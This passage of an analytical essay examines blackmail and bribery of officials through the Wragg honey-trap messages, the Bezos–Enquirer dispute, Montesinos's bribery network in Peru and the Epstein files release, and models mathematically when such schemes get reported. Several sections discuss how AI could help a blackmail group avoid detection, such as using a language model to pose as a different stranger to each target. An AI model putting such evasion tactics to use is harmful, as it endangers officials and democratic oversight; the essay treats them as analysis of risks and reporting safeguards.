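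In January 2022 Wragg had accused Boris Johnson's government of threatening rebel MPs with embarrassing stories and cuts to spending in their constituencies. He said this looked like blackmail and advised colleagues to go to the Speaker and the head of the Metropolitan Police, according to ITV News' *Police will not investigate Tory MPs' claims they were blackmailed* (2022). But two years later he told neither his flatmates nor, apparently, the police what was happening to him. He spoke only when a journalist approached him after the Politico story. He then gave up his committee posts and left the parliamentary party, and he went to hospital with suicidal thoughts.

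### Reports that nobody connected

The police received their first report within six weeks of the first known approach, while the first news story appeared more than six months after it. Two MPs reported unsolicited explicit images to the Metropolitan Police in October, November and March, and the force passed the information to Parliament's security officials. On 19 March the Conservative MP Luke Evans complained to Leicestershire Police about a picture of a naked woman that a stranger had sent him. He also told his party's chief whip, who is responsible for discipline.

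None of these reports stopped the messages. The Metropolitan Police said it had no indication at that stage of how many people the sender was approaching. Apart from the men in Bournemouth, no target seems to have realised there were others until Politico published its article. One former MP recognised the "Charlie" who had messaged him as soon as he read it.

There were several reports over five months, but the scheme continued until journalists connected them. This counts against the sceptics' view, since they tend to assume that one report is enough to stop a scheme.

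If two or three of the 15 known targets went to the police, the reporting rate was between 13 and 20 per cent, and it would be lower if there were dozens of targets. But those MPs were complaining about unsolicited pictures and risked little by reporting them. Wragg, who had a secret and felt threatened, said nothing for weeks, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

The criminal case is unfinished. Police arrested a man in June 2024, and in September 2025 prosecutors charged Oliver Steadman, a former Labour councillor in London, with one count of blackmail and five of improper use of a public communications network. Martin reported in *Labour politician charged over 'honey trap' WhatsApp messages sent to MPs* that prosecutors allege he made "unwarranted demands" for the phone numbers of up to 12 people. Four of the communications charges concern indecent images that he allegedly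 sent to four other people.

Steadman has pleaded not guilty to blackmail. Henrys reported in *Ex-Labour councillor denies blackmail plot against Tory MP* that Steadman had not yet entered pleas on the other charges and that his trial should start on 4 October 2027. No court has decided who Charlie was or whether anyone blackmailed Wragg. Police have said they do not think a foreign state was involved.

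### Bezos publishes the emails

In January 2019 the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, revealed that Jeff Bezos was having an affair with Lauren Sanchez, a former television presenter. Bezos, who founded Amazon and owns The Washington Post, hired investigators to find out how the Enquirer had got the couple's private messages.

According to Bezos, the Enquirer's owner, American Media, then threatened to publish intimate photos of the two of them. WHYY's *AP Sources* reports that he said the company demanded he stop investigating how the paper had got his messages and state publicly that its coverage of him was not politically motivated. He said the company did not ask for money.

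On 7 February Bezos published the company's emails in an online essay, as Raftery (2019) reported in *Jeff Bezos Publishes Emails From National Enquirer Threatening to Leak Salacious Photos*. He did not publish the photos, but the emails described them, including one taken "below the belt", so millions of people learned about pictures that few had known existed. He also gave up any chance of keeping them private through a deal. But he could continue his investigation, and he did not have to sign a statement that he seems to have thought untrue.

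American Media (2019) said that it had "acted lawfully" in reporting the story and had been in "good faith negotiations" with Bezos, but that its board would investigate his claims. A lawyer for David Pecker, its chief executive, denied any extortion, according to WGBH's *Tabloid CEO's Lawyer Denies Enquirer Tried To Extort Bezos* (2019).

American Media had a particular reason to fear publicity. It had paid a former Playboy model $150,000 for her story of an affair with Donald Trump, then kept the story out of print until after the 2016 election. In September 2018 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2018) agreed not to prosecute the company over this if it cooperated and broke no laws. When Bezos published the emails, he therefore exposed the company to charges over the payment.

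Federal prosecutors looked into whether American Media had broken the agreement. But they had reason to keep the agreement in place, because it secured Pecker's testimony in any later case about the hush money. An extortion case would also have been uncertain, because under federal law the threatener must want money or some other "thing of value", and the courts had not settled whether a public statement counts. A lawyer who represents victims of sexual blackmail thought Bezos had described a clear case of criminal coercion, while a former federal prosecutor thought a conviction was far from assured. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over the emails, so no court has decided whether they amounted to extortion.

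An official who reports a demand for a favour might have the same trouble. Wragg's complaint in 2022 ended when detectives "determined that no criminal offences have been identified", according to BBC News' *MP blackmail claims*. But Bezos did not need a conviction, because once the public knew about the photos and the demands, printing the photos would have done him less harm and would have looked like proof of his story.

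Bezos also had proof to publish because he was dealing with a known company, which left emails with names on them. Such a company can sign a promise of silence, and breaking that promise would hurt its reputation. An anonymous group is harder to expose, but its targets have less reason to trust that it will stay silent.

The tabloid spent heavily before it made any demand. The Wall Street Journal reported that American Media had paid Sanchez's brother $200,000 for the couple's secrets, according to Fox Business' *Jeff Bezos affair saga with National Enquirer reaches final chapter*. AI would have saved the company very little of this, since the money bought access and such photos are easy to interpret without AI.

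### When a target can tell the secret first

A target who publishes their own secret makes exposure certain, so publishing is worthwhile only if it does much less harm than exposure by someone else. In the starting case, a legislator would lose 100 if an affair were exposed, and expects to lose 50 by refusing and 40 by obeying. Telling the voters first is the best choice only if the legislator would lose less than 40 by doing so. That may be realistic for an affair, because the legislator can choose the moment, tell the family beforehand and appear as the victim of a crime.

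The calculation changes if the secret is likely to come out anyway. If there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else will reveal it, the expected loss is 95 from refusing and 112 from obeying. The target's best choice is then to reveal it first, provided the loss from doing so is less than 95. Bezos was in roughly this position, because the Enquirer had already revealed the affair itself.

So was Alexander Hamilton. While he was the first US Treasury secretary, he had an affair with Maria Reynolds and paid her husband, James, more than $1,000 to keep it quiet. In 1792 three members of Congress told Hamilton they suspected that he and James Reynolds were speculating with public money. Hamilton showed them the letters about the affair, and they dropped the matter. In 1797 a journalist published the accusation of corruption. Hamilton replied with a pamphlet, *Observations on Certain Documents*,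 in which he admitted the affair and printed the letters to show that he had not stolen anything.

Hamilton's pamphlet did lasting damage to his reputation. He published it because people were now accusing him of something worse, and the embarrassing truth was his defence. He had earlier paid to keep the same secret before it came out, so his case shows both compliance and publication. Neither his case nor Bezos's shows that a prominent person will reveal a secret that has not already begun to come out.

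Both men also had a secret that was embarrassing but would not send them to prison. An official who took a bribe cannot protect himself by disclosing it first, because a confession may lead to prosecution as well as disgrace, and might do him more harm than the blackmailer could. This gives a blackmailer a reason to look for crimes, or to create them by paying targets or making them complicit.

Exposing some secrets would put other people in danger. A legislator might be hiding a relative's escape from a violent husband, the name of an informant, or a relationship with someone whose own government would imprison them for it. The legislator might be willing to accept the embarrassment but has no right to accept the danger on the other person's behalf. Even reporting the threat confidentially might feel like a betrayal if it means writing down that person's name.

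Complying once also makes it harder for a target to go public, since someone in Wragg's position would have to admit to complying as well as to the original secret. Bezos avoided this problem because he published before he had given the company anything.

### The arithmetic of reporting

Let *r* now stand for the chance that any one target reports the threat. If *n* targets decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is

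(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

The table shows the results for schemes of different sizes. A bare majority of the US House of Representatives is 218.

| Chance that each target reports | 3 targets | 10 targets | 50 targets | 218 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 61% | 11% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 8% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.001% | almost nil |

A group that threatens 218 members has at least an even chance of keeping the threats hidden only if each member's chance of reporting is below one in 300. With three targets, that chance can be as high as about one in five.

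The chance that someone reports the scheme rises with time as well as with the number of targets. If each of ten officials has a 5 per cent chance of reporting each year, the chance that nobody has reported after five years is 8 per cent, the same as for fifty officials after one year. People retire, divorce, become religious or learn that they are dying, and any of these may change their minds about keeping a secret.

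The cases call several of the formula's assumptions into question. One is that any report ends the scheme, which the Westminster messages plainly contradict. If *k* is the chance that a given report leads someone to uncover the scheme, the chance of staying hidden is (1 − *rk*)ⁿ. With 50 targets and *r* at 5 per cent, that chance rises from 8 to 53 per cent if only one report in four leads to discovery.

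AI could lower *k*. The Westminster targets could recognise one another's stories because the sender kept using the same two names and a similar opening. With a language model, a group could contact each target as a different stranger, with a different history and way of writing. Police who received three such complaints would have little reason to connect them. The demands would be harder to disguise if they all concerned the same bill.

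It is also doubtful that targets decide independently whether to report, since one report can prompt others. Politico knew of six men, and within a week at least 15 had emerged. Zeffman was relieved to learn that he was one of many. This doesn't affect the chance of a first report, but it makes that report much more dangerous to the scheme if the public hears of it. A group might survive one official's complaint by denying everything, but it probably wouldn't survive fifteen similar complaints.

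But what the targets have in common can also keep all of them quiet. Suppose there is an even chance that the police are secretly working for the blackmailer. If they are, every target knows this and none reports. If they are not, each target has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. Each target's overall chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but the chance that all 218 threats stay hidden rises from 11 per cent to 51 per cent. The table therefore understates the chance that threats stay hidden in countries where officials have good reason to distrust the police.

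AI might also help a group avoid the people most likely to report. If it cut *r* from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance of keeping threats to 50 officials hidden would rise from 8 to 61 per cent. This is probably the most serious objection to the sceptics' arithmetic, though nobody has shown that a model can predict who would report a threat.

Wragg's case shows how hard it might be to predict who will comply. Judging by his public record in 2023, he would have looked like a terrible target, because the MP had met a detective to complain about alleged blackmail and had urged others to do the same. His private messages might have suggested otherwise, since he was lonely that winter and liked Charlie's confident manner. But a group can read only the messages it obtains, and few people write down what they would do if somebody threatened them.

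### A few votes instead of a majority

A group seldom needs 218 members to decide a House vote, because most members have already made up their minds. A bill that would pass by 220 votes to 213 fails if four supporters switch sides, or if seven stay away, because a tie defeats it.

If *r* is 5 per cent, threats to four members have an 81 per cent chance of staying hidden. Backlash is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a small group could blackmail a whole legislature into obedience, but a weak reason to doubt that it could swing a close vote.

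If one member in fifty would give in, as supposed earlier, the bill's 220 supporters should include about four who would. To find them, the group would have to search the private data of all 220, which AI makes affordable. It would have no spares if one of the four fell ill or changed their mind. It would also have to identify the four correctly, because if only one in five of the people it threatens obeys, it must threaten 20 to get four votes, and the chance that none of them reports it drops to 36 per cent.

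Party leaders count their expected votes before a close division, and they will want to know why a reliable supporter is suddenly missing. They may replace the lost vote by offering another member a concession. A member who was already wavering could switch without arousing much suspicion, but there may be only a dozen such members, and perhaps none of them has a usable secret.

Different people may also decide the next close vote. Four members who can defeat a farm bill might be irrelevant to a vote on surveillance. A group that wants lasting influence over a legislature must either control more people, which raises the risk that someone will report it, or choose people whose positions matter repeatedly, such as a committee chair who decides which bills get a hearing. Lasting influence is easier to get over a court, because the same few judges decide case after case.

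### Where an official can report

Britain's Parliament encouraged anyone who had received the messages to contact its security department, partly to protect them from blackmail, according to The Record's *British police investigating 'honey trap' WhatsApp messages sent to MPs*. London's police also have a team for crimes involving Parliament, the Parliamentary Liaison and Investigation Team. Its investigation led to the charges, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Man charged following investigation into a series of unsolicited messages*. An MP can therefore report a threat without telling the press or voters.

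The party whips are less obvious people to tell, although Evans told his. The whips' job is to get MPs to vote with their party, so an MP considering a rebellion may not want them to know about an affair. When Wragg accused the whips of making threats in 2022, Johnson said he had seen no evidence, and one of his ministers called the claims "nonsense" and accused Wragg of seeking attention. Other MPs who felt under pressure could see how the government might treat them if they complained.

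An official also needs a way to report a threat that comes from the government itself. Members of the US Congress can go to the Capitol Police, which answers to Congress, as well as to the FBI, which answers to the executive. In Britain, Wragg advised going first to the Speaker, who is also independent of the government.

Confidential reporting helps most against large schemes. If it raised *r* from 1 to 5 per cent, at least one report would become very likely with 50 targets but remain unlikely with three. Whoever receives the reports also has to compare them. Parliament's security officials heard about the first complaints months before Wragg met Charlie. A warning that described the approach without naming anyone might have reached him in time, though one MP told the BBC that members get security warnings constantly and ought to know better.

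Confidentiality helps an official much less if they are hiding a crime, because a security department can hardly promise to ignore a bribe. Prosecutors can offer more. They agreed not to prosecute American Media in return for its cooperation, and they could make a similar deal with a legislator who helped them catch a blackmailer. But the legislator or their lawyer would have to approach prosecutors before knowing whether they would agree, and they might refuse to overlook the corruption that had made the legislator vulnerable.

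## Montesinos in Peru and the long-term control of many officials

Officials find it hardest to report a threat when they are hiding a crime, and someone who wants to control them can give them a crime to hide by bribing them. Vladimiro Montesinos, intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori (1990–2000), did this on a large scale in Peru. He kept contracts, receipts and secret videotapes of his deals.

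The army discharged Montesinos, an officer, on charges of selling secret documents to the United States. In the 1980s he was a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Fujimori, a political novice without a party, made him an adviser and put him in charge of the national intelligence service, the SIN. In April 1992 Fujimori closed Congress, suspended the constitution and fired judges and prosecutors en masse. Foreign governments pressed him to restore elections, and he did. But according to *The Permanent Coup* (2005), he then worked to make the restored institutions harmless, with Montesinos directing the effort from the SIN's headquarters.

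The best account of Montesinos's methods is *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), by the Stanford researchers McMillan and Zoido. They used transcripts of 66 of his meetings, some of his bribe receipts, testimony to Congress and their own interviews. Their data cover 1998 to 2000, when he was trying to win Fujimori a third term.

### What a judge, a legislator and a television channel cost

| Whom Montesinos paid | Usual monthly payment | Monthly total for the group |
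|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges (a guess) |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| *El Tío*, a tabloid newspaper | About $60,000 | No estimate |
| Channel 2 | $500,000 | More than $3 million for all channels |
| Channel 4, the most watched | $1.5 million | (included above) |

McMillan and Zoido found that the typical television channel owner received about 100 times as much as a politician, who received somewhat more than a judge. That ratio fits Channel 4 best, while Channel 2 received 25 to 50 times the $10,000 to $20,000 that most opposition legislators on the payroll got.

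They reasoned that Montesinos paid most to those he most feared, so the size of each bribe indicates how strongly the recipient's institution could check the government. On that measure, television was the strongest check. His own words in one recording support this. He dismissed the serious newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, and said he worried about Channel 4 because it reached two million people.

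The price of a bribe depends partly on how easily the buyer can go elsewhere. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos could choose from 69 opposition members and turn away anyone who asked too much. He paid twelve to change parties, two more than he needed, so losing any one of them would not end the majority. He paid another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges, but he needed every widely watched TV channel, because a single independent one could broadcast what he was doing to the whole country.

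The totals are a better comparison than the individual bribes. Television cost Montesinos roughly ten times as much as Congress, which is still a large difference but much less than the hundredfold gap between individual bribes. Part of the difference may reflect the owners' wealth. A few thousand dollars a month was two or three times a senior judge's salary, but it would hardly have interested the owner of a television channel, even one of the several who were heavily in debt.

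McMillan and Zoido also had a deeper explanation. Citizens can bring down a government that breaks the rules, but each will act only if they expect many others to act too. Television tells everyone about an offence and lets everyone know that the others have heard. The two researchers put the argument in symbols. Let *V*(*M*, *J*) be what control is worth to Montesinos, where *M* is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and *J* does the same for the judges. They argue that

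*V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, but *V*(0, 1) = 0.

"How to Subvert Democracy" argues that control of the judges is worth nothing without control of the media, which has some value on its own. The first claim is probably too strong as a general rule. The paper itself notes that Russians in the 1990s had plenty of evidence of corruption and did not depose their government. Still, the prices Montesinos paid are discouraging for anyone hoping to rule through compromised officials. Legislators cost less to bribe than television channels, and controlling them would have been of little use if television had been free to report it.

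Later work has changed some of the figures. McMillan and Zoido's first draft put bribes to Supreme Court judges at around $25,000 a month, but they came to think that the source for that figure had probably added several payments together. *The Politics of Illusion* (Calderón Bentin 2018) gives Channel 4's total for 1999 and 2000 as $22.7 million, compared with $9 million in the contract that McMillan and Zoido cite. Both changes widen the gap between what television channels and judges received.

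### How the payment and the threat worked together

In the earlier decision rule, a bribe adds to the reasons for obeying. If the payment is worth *w* to the official, the official obeys when

*w* + *L*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) > *C*.

The legislator who doubted the blackmailer's promise of silence refused because the left side of this inequality was 10 and the right side was 20. A payment worth 15 would raise the left side to 25, which is enough for the legislator to comply. A blackmailer who can pay therefore doesn't need a terrifying secret or a reputation for keeping promises.

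Montesinos usually paid by the month, because a person who has already received a large lump sum has less reason to stay loyal. He told one official to come every month for "a little envelope". He also let people bargain. By his own account, one congressman rejected an offer of five thousand a month, saying he would spend it in a week, and got twenty thousand. Blackmail victims want the blackmail to end, but McMillan and Zoido suggest that Montesinos left the people he paid a profit so that they would want the arrangement to continue.

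Montesinos kept records that could expose the officials he bribed. Legislators who changed sides signed a receipt for the bribe, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a pledge on congressional notepaper. One signatory pledged to take instructions directly from "the bearer of this document". A newspaper could have printed that pledge, even though no court would have enforced it. Montesinos also made sure that his cameras recorded people accepting the cash. In a taped meeting reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's riveting candid camera of corruption*, he assured one senior judge that there would be no receipt for the judge's extra $10,000 a month, but McMillan and Zoido later listed two receipts under that judge's name.

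The tapes showed Montesinos committing the same crime as the people he recorded, so releasing one to punish a disloyal judge would have incriminated him too. In Shavell and Spier's model, such a threat has no value. McMillan and Zoido accept that he could use the tapes "only if all collapsed", when he would have little left to lose. The tapes were therefore a poor way to demand a particular vote, but they gave everyone who appeared on them a reason to keep the system in place.

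His contract with Channel 2 gave him a better guarantee. Each month the channel gave him a letter of credit for $500,000, the same amount as the bribe he paid it, and he was to destroy the letter once the channel had done what it agreed to do. He could have punished the channel by cashing the letter, without revealing anything to the public.

Shared guilt also discouraged reporting. A legislator who went to the police would have had to confess to taking a bribe, give up the income and hope to find an honest prosecutor. Some 1,600 people later faced charges over the network. If each of them had decided independently whether to report it, the network would have had at least an even chance of staying secret for a year only if each person's chance of reporting it that year was below about one in 2,300.

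Montesinos could also survive exposure, as long as few people heard of it. In 1997 Channel 2, then still independent, reported that his income was far above his government salary, but he stayed in office for three more years. An honest judge might have denounced corrupt colleagues, but few broadcasters would have carried the story, and the tabloids Montesinos paid would have smeared the judge.

It is unclear how many visitors knew about the cameras. Calderón Bentin writes that only Montesinos and a few of his closest staff did, but that seems too sweeping, because McMillan and Zoido quote a conversation in which he tells someone "It is already filmed". A tape cannot deter a person who does not know it exists, so visitors who suspected nothing must have complied because of the money and the knowledge of their own guilt. Other writers have suggested that Montesinos recorded his meetings to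 keep accounts, or out of vanity.

The cameras also protected him from his employer. The tapes could destroy the president, which made it dangerous for Fujimori to dismiss him.

### The thin evidence of blackmail

Montesinos did use blackmail in the strict sense. SIN agents hid cameras in a brothel, and he used the films to pressure the people in them, who reportedly included military officers. After his arrest, judges gave dozens of these tapes to the Roman Catholic Church to return to the people filmed. McMillan and Zoido cover this in a few sentences and do not say what he demanded or whether anyone obeyed.

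Montesinos's control of promotions is a simpler explanation for the army's loyalty than blackmail. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy. An officer who owed him his rank and hoped for another promotion had reason to be loyal even if Montesinos could not blackmail him over a visit to a brothel.

The records probably understate the blackmail, because bribery left receipts while the victims of the brothel films had strong reasons to keep quiet. Returning the tapes to them protected their privacy but removed evidence from the historical record.

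Few people have been better placed than Montesinos to rule by secrets alone. He tapped the telephones of allies as well as enemies, and 25 screens on his office wall showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places such as Congress, the courts and the presidential palace. Yet he paid nearly all the opposition legislators he recruited, and one who apparently received no money got help with legal problems instead. This suggests that finding secrets was not the main obstacle to controlling a legislature.

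This doesn't prove that threats would have failed, because he could easily afford the bribes. Bribing a majority in Congress took less than a third of what he could spend each month from the SIN's official budget alone. A group without such funds might have to try threats. But his choice is still informative, because he could have used either method. A legislator who is making money has less reason to report the scheme than one who is only afraid. McMillan and Zoido also think he avoided violence against prominent people partly because others might then have refused to deal with him.

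Montesinos's harshest known punishment of a media owner did not rely on a secret. Baruch Ivcher, the Israeli-born majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. After the channel's critical reports in 1997, the government took away his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders friendly to Montesinos. This silenced the channel but set off noisy protests in Lima and led the US House of Representatives to pass a resolution of condemnation. Owners of other channels could see that defiance was ruinous and that the government would pay a lot to avoid a second such case.

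Ukraine under President Leonid Kuchma is a better example of control by blackmail. McMillan and Zoido describe how the state collected information on judges, politicians and businesspeople, many of whom had taken bribes, evaded taxes or bought state companies in dubious sales. Kuchma kept them obedient by threatening to prosecute them. His threat was much more believable than an anonymous one, because a president who controls the prosecutors can charge those who disobey, leave the rest alone, and lose little by doing so. This kind of control depends at least as much on holding office as on knowing secrets.

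### The work of handling

Montesinos seems to have spent much of his time dealing with people, though he once called information an addiction. He said he met the television owners at 12.30 every day to plan the evening news. He complained that negotiations with one congresswoman took about three weeks because her husband kept advising her. She got $50,000 a month, far more than most. He called people "brother" and told them they were a team.

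Many of them wanted favours as well as cash. One judge on the National Elections Board obtained jobs for his wife and son and payment for his daughter's education in the United States, and Montesinos added a first-class air ticket. Montesinos also persuaded a bank's managing director to refinance about $13 million that two television channels owed the bank, and in return he solved a tax problem for the banker.

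Montesinos then had to check that people did what he had paid for. He told one channel owner that his staff transcribed broadcasts 24 hours a day and measured how much time each channel gave to each side. His five informants in the opposition parties could tell him what their colleagues were planning. According to McMillan and Zoido's working paper, he secretly compared the signatures on documents with those on the signers' identity cards, though nobody had tried to cheat him with a false signature.

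All this took a large staff. About a quarter of the SIN's official budget of $1.5 million a month went on salaries and running costs, though this also covered the agency's other duties. Giving each of 1,600 people just one hour of attention a month would have occupied about ten full-time staff.

AI could now do some of this work.

| Task | How Montesinos did it | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
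| Finding out what people want or fear | Phone taps, hidden cameras, informants | Most of the listening and sorting, once someone has installed the taps |
| Agreeing terms | Long personal meetings | Advice and drafting, though officials may insist on meeting someone who can deliver |
| Paying | Cash from secret state funds | The accounts, but not the money |
| Checking performance | Staff who transcribed broadcasts | Nearly all checks on public acts |
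| Doing favours | Friendly judges, promotions, tax relief | Almost nothing |
| Avoiding arrest | Influence over the courts and the army | Almost nothing |

The savings would have been small compared with his other costs. Five private channels broadcasting day and night produce about 3,600 hours a month. At the 65 cents per hour that the Enron researchers paid to process recordings, an AI system could monitor all five channels for about $2,300, while the bribes to television came to more than $3 million.

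Many rich people could afford to pay 17 legislators, and they would not need AI to do so. A private group would find Montesinos's position hardest to copy. He could tap phones without fearing the police, offer a judge a better post, and rely on other judges if someone complained. AI would be most useful to a person who already had these advantages, such as the intelligence chief of a government that has stopped obeying its own laws.

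### Sixty-six days

On 14 September 2000, two of Fujimori's opponents, Luis Iberico and Fernando Olivera, played reporters a videotape at a hotel in Lima. It showed Montesinos counting out $15,000 for Alberto Kouri, who had won a seat in Congress for the main opposition party that year and then joined Fujimori's. The tape ran for 56 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Secret video thrusts Peru spy chief into political scandal*, but Calderón Bentin notes that handing over the money took less than two minutes.

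In April 2004 McMillan and Zoido wrote that nobody knew how the tape had left Montesinos's office. Their final version, published that autumn, named his trusted bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, as the person who leaked it. Montesinos testified that she did so because she was jealous of his mistress, according to NZ Herald's *Spy chief cites jealousy*. By then she had made a deal with prosecutors and become their star witness in dozens of trials, so he had reason to belittle her motives.

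Montesinos and Kouri both had reason to keep the tape secret, because both would suffer if it came out. The bookkeeper had less reason, since it did not show her taking a bribe. Keeping records on so many people required staff with access to them, and each of those staff members was a danger to Montesinos. An AI system could have kept his accounts without a human bookkeeper's jealousy, which might have made the archive safer. But someone with access to a digital archive might copy all of it in minutes, whereas the bookkeeper had to carry a cassette out of the building.

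Canal N, a cable channel owned by *El Comercio*, was the only private channel that Montesinos had not bought. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and he may have thought it too small to matter. It showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who didn't have the channel. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan, which probably made the scandal worse.

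Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down and warned their owners, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." The tapes seemed designed for this moment, but the owners broadcast the Kouri video anyway. McMillan and Zoido suggest that too many people already knew about it. The owners may also have concluded that their own secrets would probably come out whatever they did. A threat of exposure has little force in that case, as the Finnish blackmailer found after his botched upload.

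The tapes also did not protect Montesinos from the president. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire". Within 48 hours of the broadcast, Fujimori had fired him anyway, promised to dismantle the SIN and called new elections in which he would not run. Montesinos fled to Panama and then Venezuela, where the authorities later arrested him. On 19 November, 66 days after the press conference, Fujimori resigned while staying at a hotel in Tokyo.

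The government had other troubles. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 per cent a year since 1998, and many Peruvians believed that Fujimori had rigged the election that spring. In August he announced that his forces had intercepted weapons bound for Colombian guerrillas, but a Colombian magazine then revealed that his government had helped to trade them. His approval rating was still 53 per cent, according to Calderón Bentin. Santander Joo and Domínguez Avila (2019), in *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government*, argue that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules contributed to its end. The tape could still have been decisive, though perhaps only because the opposition was already angry.

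The form of the evidence also mattered. Newspapers had accused Montesinos of corruption for years, and he had answered with denials and counter-accusations, but he could not do that with a film of himself counting banknotes. A politician in Kouri's position today might say that AI had generated the video, and some supporters would believe it.

### A danger to its keeper, or ten years of success

One lesson people draw from Peru is that an archive of compromising material endangers whoever keeps it. Investigators found about 700 tapes at Montesinos's home and more than 1,600 at the SIN. He had collected them as insurance, but they became evidence for the prosecution. American RadioWorks' *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe* described 79 indictments against him and hundreds of others. Without the tapes, prosecutors would have had to rely much more on accomplices' testimony.

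The system worked for about ten years, longer than most governments last, but for most of that time Montesinos did not rely on bribery to control Congress. *The Permanent Coup* recounts that in 1995 Fujimori won 64 per cent of the vote and his supporters won an absolute majority in Congress. Fujimori was popular because inflation had fallen and the police had captured the leader of the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. The known deals with opposition legislators date from April and May 2000, so the majority that Montesinos bought lasted less than five months before the tape appeared.

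The big payments to television also came late. Channel 4 received money in October 1998, and the written contracts that McMillan and Zoido describe began in November 1999. Their data start in 1998 and may miss earlier bribes. Montesinos's influence over the army and the courts lasted longer, but much of it came from his power over careers. By 1997, 73 per cent of judges held provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them.

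The ten years are therefore good evidence that a popular government can weaken the institutions meant to restrain it, but much weaker evidence that anyone can use compromising material to control officials for a decade. A short-lived scheme may still achieve its purpose. Television coverage stayed favorable until Fujimori had won a third term, which was as long as Montesinos needed.

His downfall also may not be typical. Historians know so much about Montesinos because his archive became public. A spy chief who burned his files in time, or whose bookkeeper stayed loyal, would have left far less to study. Exposure does not always bring down a government either. In 2000 an opposition politician in Ukraine released recordings that a bodyguard had secretly made in Kuchma's office, which included orders to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out and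 stayed in power.

Unlike the Peruvian tapes, a modern archive of stolen messages would not show its keeper handing over cash. But the keeper would still have to explain having it, and the record of searches could be damaging, as it was for the Finnish blackmailer who searched for politicians among the patients. A group that can easily search an official's mail again whenever it needs to might keep less, because it has no need for files on people it may never threaten. It would still have to keep the mail or a way to access it.

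People can also go on fearing an archive after its keeper has lost control of it. In February 2001 Montesinos was in hiding and the public had seen only a few of the tapes, but The Washington Times (2001) reported that suspicions about the rest were causing panic among leading Peruvians and overshadowing the presidential campaign. This happened without anyone making a demand, but nobody was in a position to use the fear to tell politicians what to do.

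## The Epstein files and what scandal still costs

The unseen tapes in Peru frightened politicians because exposure could still ruin them. If AI made exposure common, voters might come to see scandal as normal, and blackmailers would then lose much of their leverage. The largest recent test of this idea is the US government's release of its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who sexually abused underage girls, knew many powerful people, and died in prison in 2019.

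In July 2025 the Justice Department and the FBI said they had found no credible evidence that Epstein blackmailed prominent people. But the release of the Epstein files made the private correspondence of many such people public at once, as a leak of officials' mailboxes might.

### Three and a half million pages

In November 2025 the House of Representatives voted 427 to 1 to make the Justice Department release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, according to JURIST's *Trump signs Epstein Files Transparency Act into law*. The Senate agreed without a recorded vote, and President Trump signed the bill on 19 November. The *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025) gave the department 30 days to publish its unclassified records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell in a searchable, downloadable form. The department could withhold victims' personal details, images of child abuse and material that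 would endanger an active investigation, but it could not withhold records to spare anyone embarrassment or damage to their reputation.

The first large batch of files appeared on 19 December 2025, the day of the deadline. *Epstein files* (Ma, 2025) reported that the official site's search box returned nothing for Trump, Bill Clinton or Bill Gates. Most of the material came six weeks late, on 30 January 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) put the total at nearly 3.5 million pages, plus more than 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. More than 500 lawyers and other reviewers had worked on the material.

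The Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticized the Justice Department's handling of the Epstein records. Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) describes the committee's findings that the department missed deadlines, concealed the names of alleged co-conspirators and failed to hide those of many victims. Lawyers for some of the victims said the mistakes had exposed nearly 100 women.

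Being named in the files is not evidence of wrongdoing. Some people are there because they once wrote to Epstein, and others because a stranger mentioned them to the FBI. The Department of Justice included everything relevant that the public had sent to the FBI, and warned that some of it might be fake.

### Reporters, volunteers and a radio listener

After two weeks, about 24 New York Times journalists had reviewed roughly 3 per cent of the Epstein files, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. At that rate, they would have needed about 15 months to finish. The newspaper therefore built an AI agent, the "Epstein Files Engine", that could answer a reporter's question within minutes and cite the relevant documents, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*.

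If a page averages 500 tokens, reading all 3.5 million pages once with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $875 at December 2026 prices. Checking the model's findings costs far more. Editors told the Reuters Institute that AI could misread the context of a message or overstate someone's connection to Epstein, so reporters treated its results as tips. For example, they might have to search flight logs to confirm a meeting mentioned in an email.

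Volunteers built their own tools. One used AI to make more than 8,100 files from an earlier congressional release searchable by person, place and date, according to 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files*. Another project, Jmail, displays Epstein's emails as if the reader had logged in to his Gmail account, and its creators have reported 25 million visitors. A separate tool checks a user's LinkedIn contacts against the names in the files.

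A BBC listener made one of the most damaging discoveries, apparently without special technology. She searched the files for initials, shortened names and places, and found an email suggesting that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, formerly Prince Andrew, had shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. She sent the email to the BBC, and by 9 February, ten days after the main release, she was describing her search on the radio. Police arrested Mountbatten-Windsor on 19 February.

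### Who lost office

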